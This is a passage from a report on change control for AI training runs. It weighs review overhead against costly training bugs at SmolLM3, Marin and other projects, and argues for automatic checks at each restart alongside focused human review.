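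CW-Lite is the most useful shortcut for code review because it lets a developer focus on the few places where outside data enters a program, such as the crawler's parser or the form that collects user ratings. This works well for filters that check a file's format but, as with rule C5, gives much less assurance for filters meant to detect poisoned data.

### Whether change control pays for itself

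Strict rules can do harm if they lead staff to bypass them. An engineer whose cluster is losing $32,000 an hour has a strong reason to edit a file directly and fill in the form later. The log of the run would then be wrong, and investigators who trusted it would look in the wrong place. xAI already had a review process when an employee changed Grok's instructions without approval, although nobody has shown that impatience was the motive. Because of such friction, Banerjee and Aarne call for research into security measures that developers would find easier to use. There seems to be no published count of how often AI staff bypass such controls.

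The opposite view is that careful change control saves more computing than it uses, because honest mistakes are common and waste a lot of it. In the clearest case, SmolLM3, a bug in the code that split the model across chips reused random numbers that should have differed, so about half the weights started out wrong. Hugging Face discovered this after 1 trillion tokens of a planned 11 trillion and restarted training. An error that wasted the same share of the hypothetical $46 million run would cost about $4.2 million, as much as 65 two-hour holds of the whole cluster.

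The Marin team accidentally switched off a safeguard against oversized updates for several thousand steps, and thinks this may have worsened the instability that followed. In the 801-30B project, a run lost its original data order when it resumed with the work divided differently among the chips. A program could detect either fault by comparing the job's settings and data order with the approved ones at each restart.

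*Numbat* (2026) provides a small before-and-after comparison of automatic checks. The first model was trained without them, on machine-learning software built for the project. The run stalled at about a fifth of its target score for 43 passes through the data, or roughly a day and a half of machine time, before anyone noticed. It had not crashed, and the training error was still falling. The later protocol caught the faults responsible, and an automatic gate compared the new run with a reference 1,403 times.

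These cases support automatic checks more strongly than they support a second approver. The errors in SmolLM3 came to light because its test scores were disappointing, not because a reviewer questioned the code. Hugging Face later discovered, by chatting with the model, that a data-processing bug had deleted every system message from the fine-tuning data. The Marin team noticed its contaminated data because of a strange score. A colleague asked to approve any of these changes might well have missed the fault, as the people who wrote them did.

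People still need to review changes, because a deliberate attacker can write one that passes the tests. Reviewers have limited time and will read more carefully if they see ten important changes a week instead of a hundred trivial ones. A developer can have software compare settings, hashes and short test runs at every launch, and send reviewers only new data, new production code and settings outside the approved ranges. The developer should also count emergency changes. If engineers need one every few days, the approved ranges are probably too narrow or the reviewers too slow, and staff will soon look for ways to bypass both.

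*Interactive Training* (2025) shows how to record interventions without slowing anyone down. The tool lets people or AI agents adjust a training run in progress and logs each adjustment so that others can replay it. Logging does not prevent bad changes, but engineers who can make urgent repairs through the tool have less reason to bypass it.
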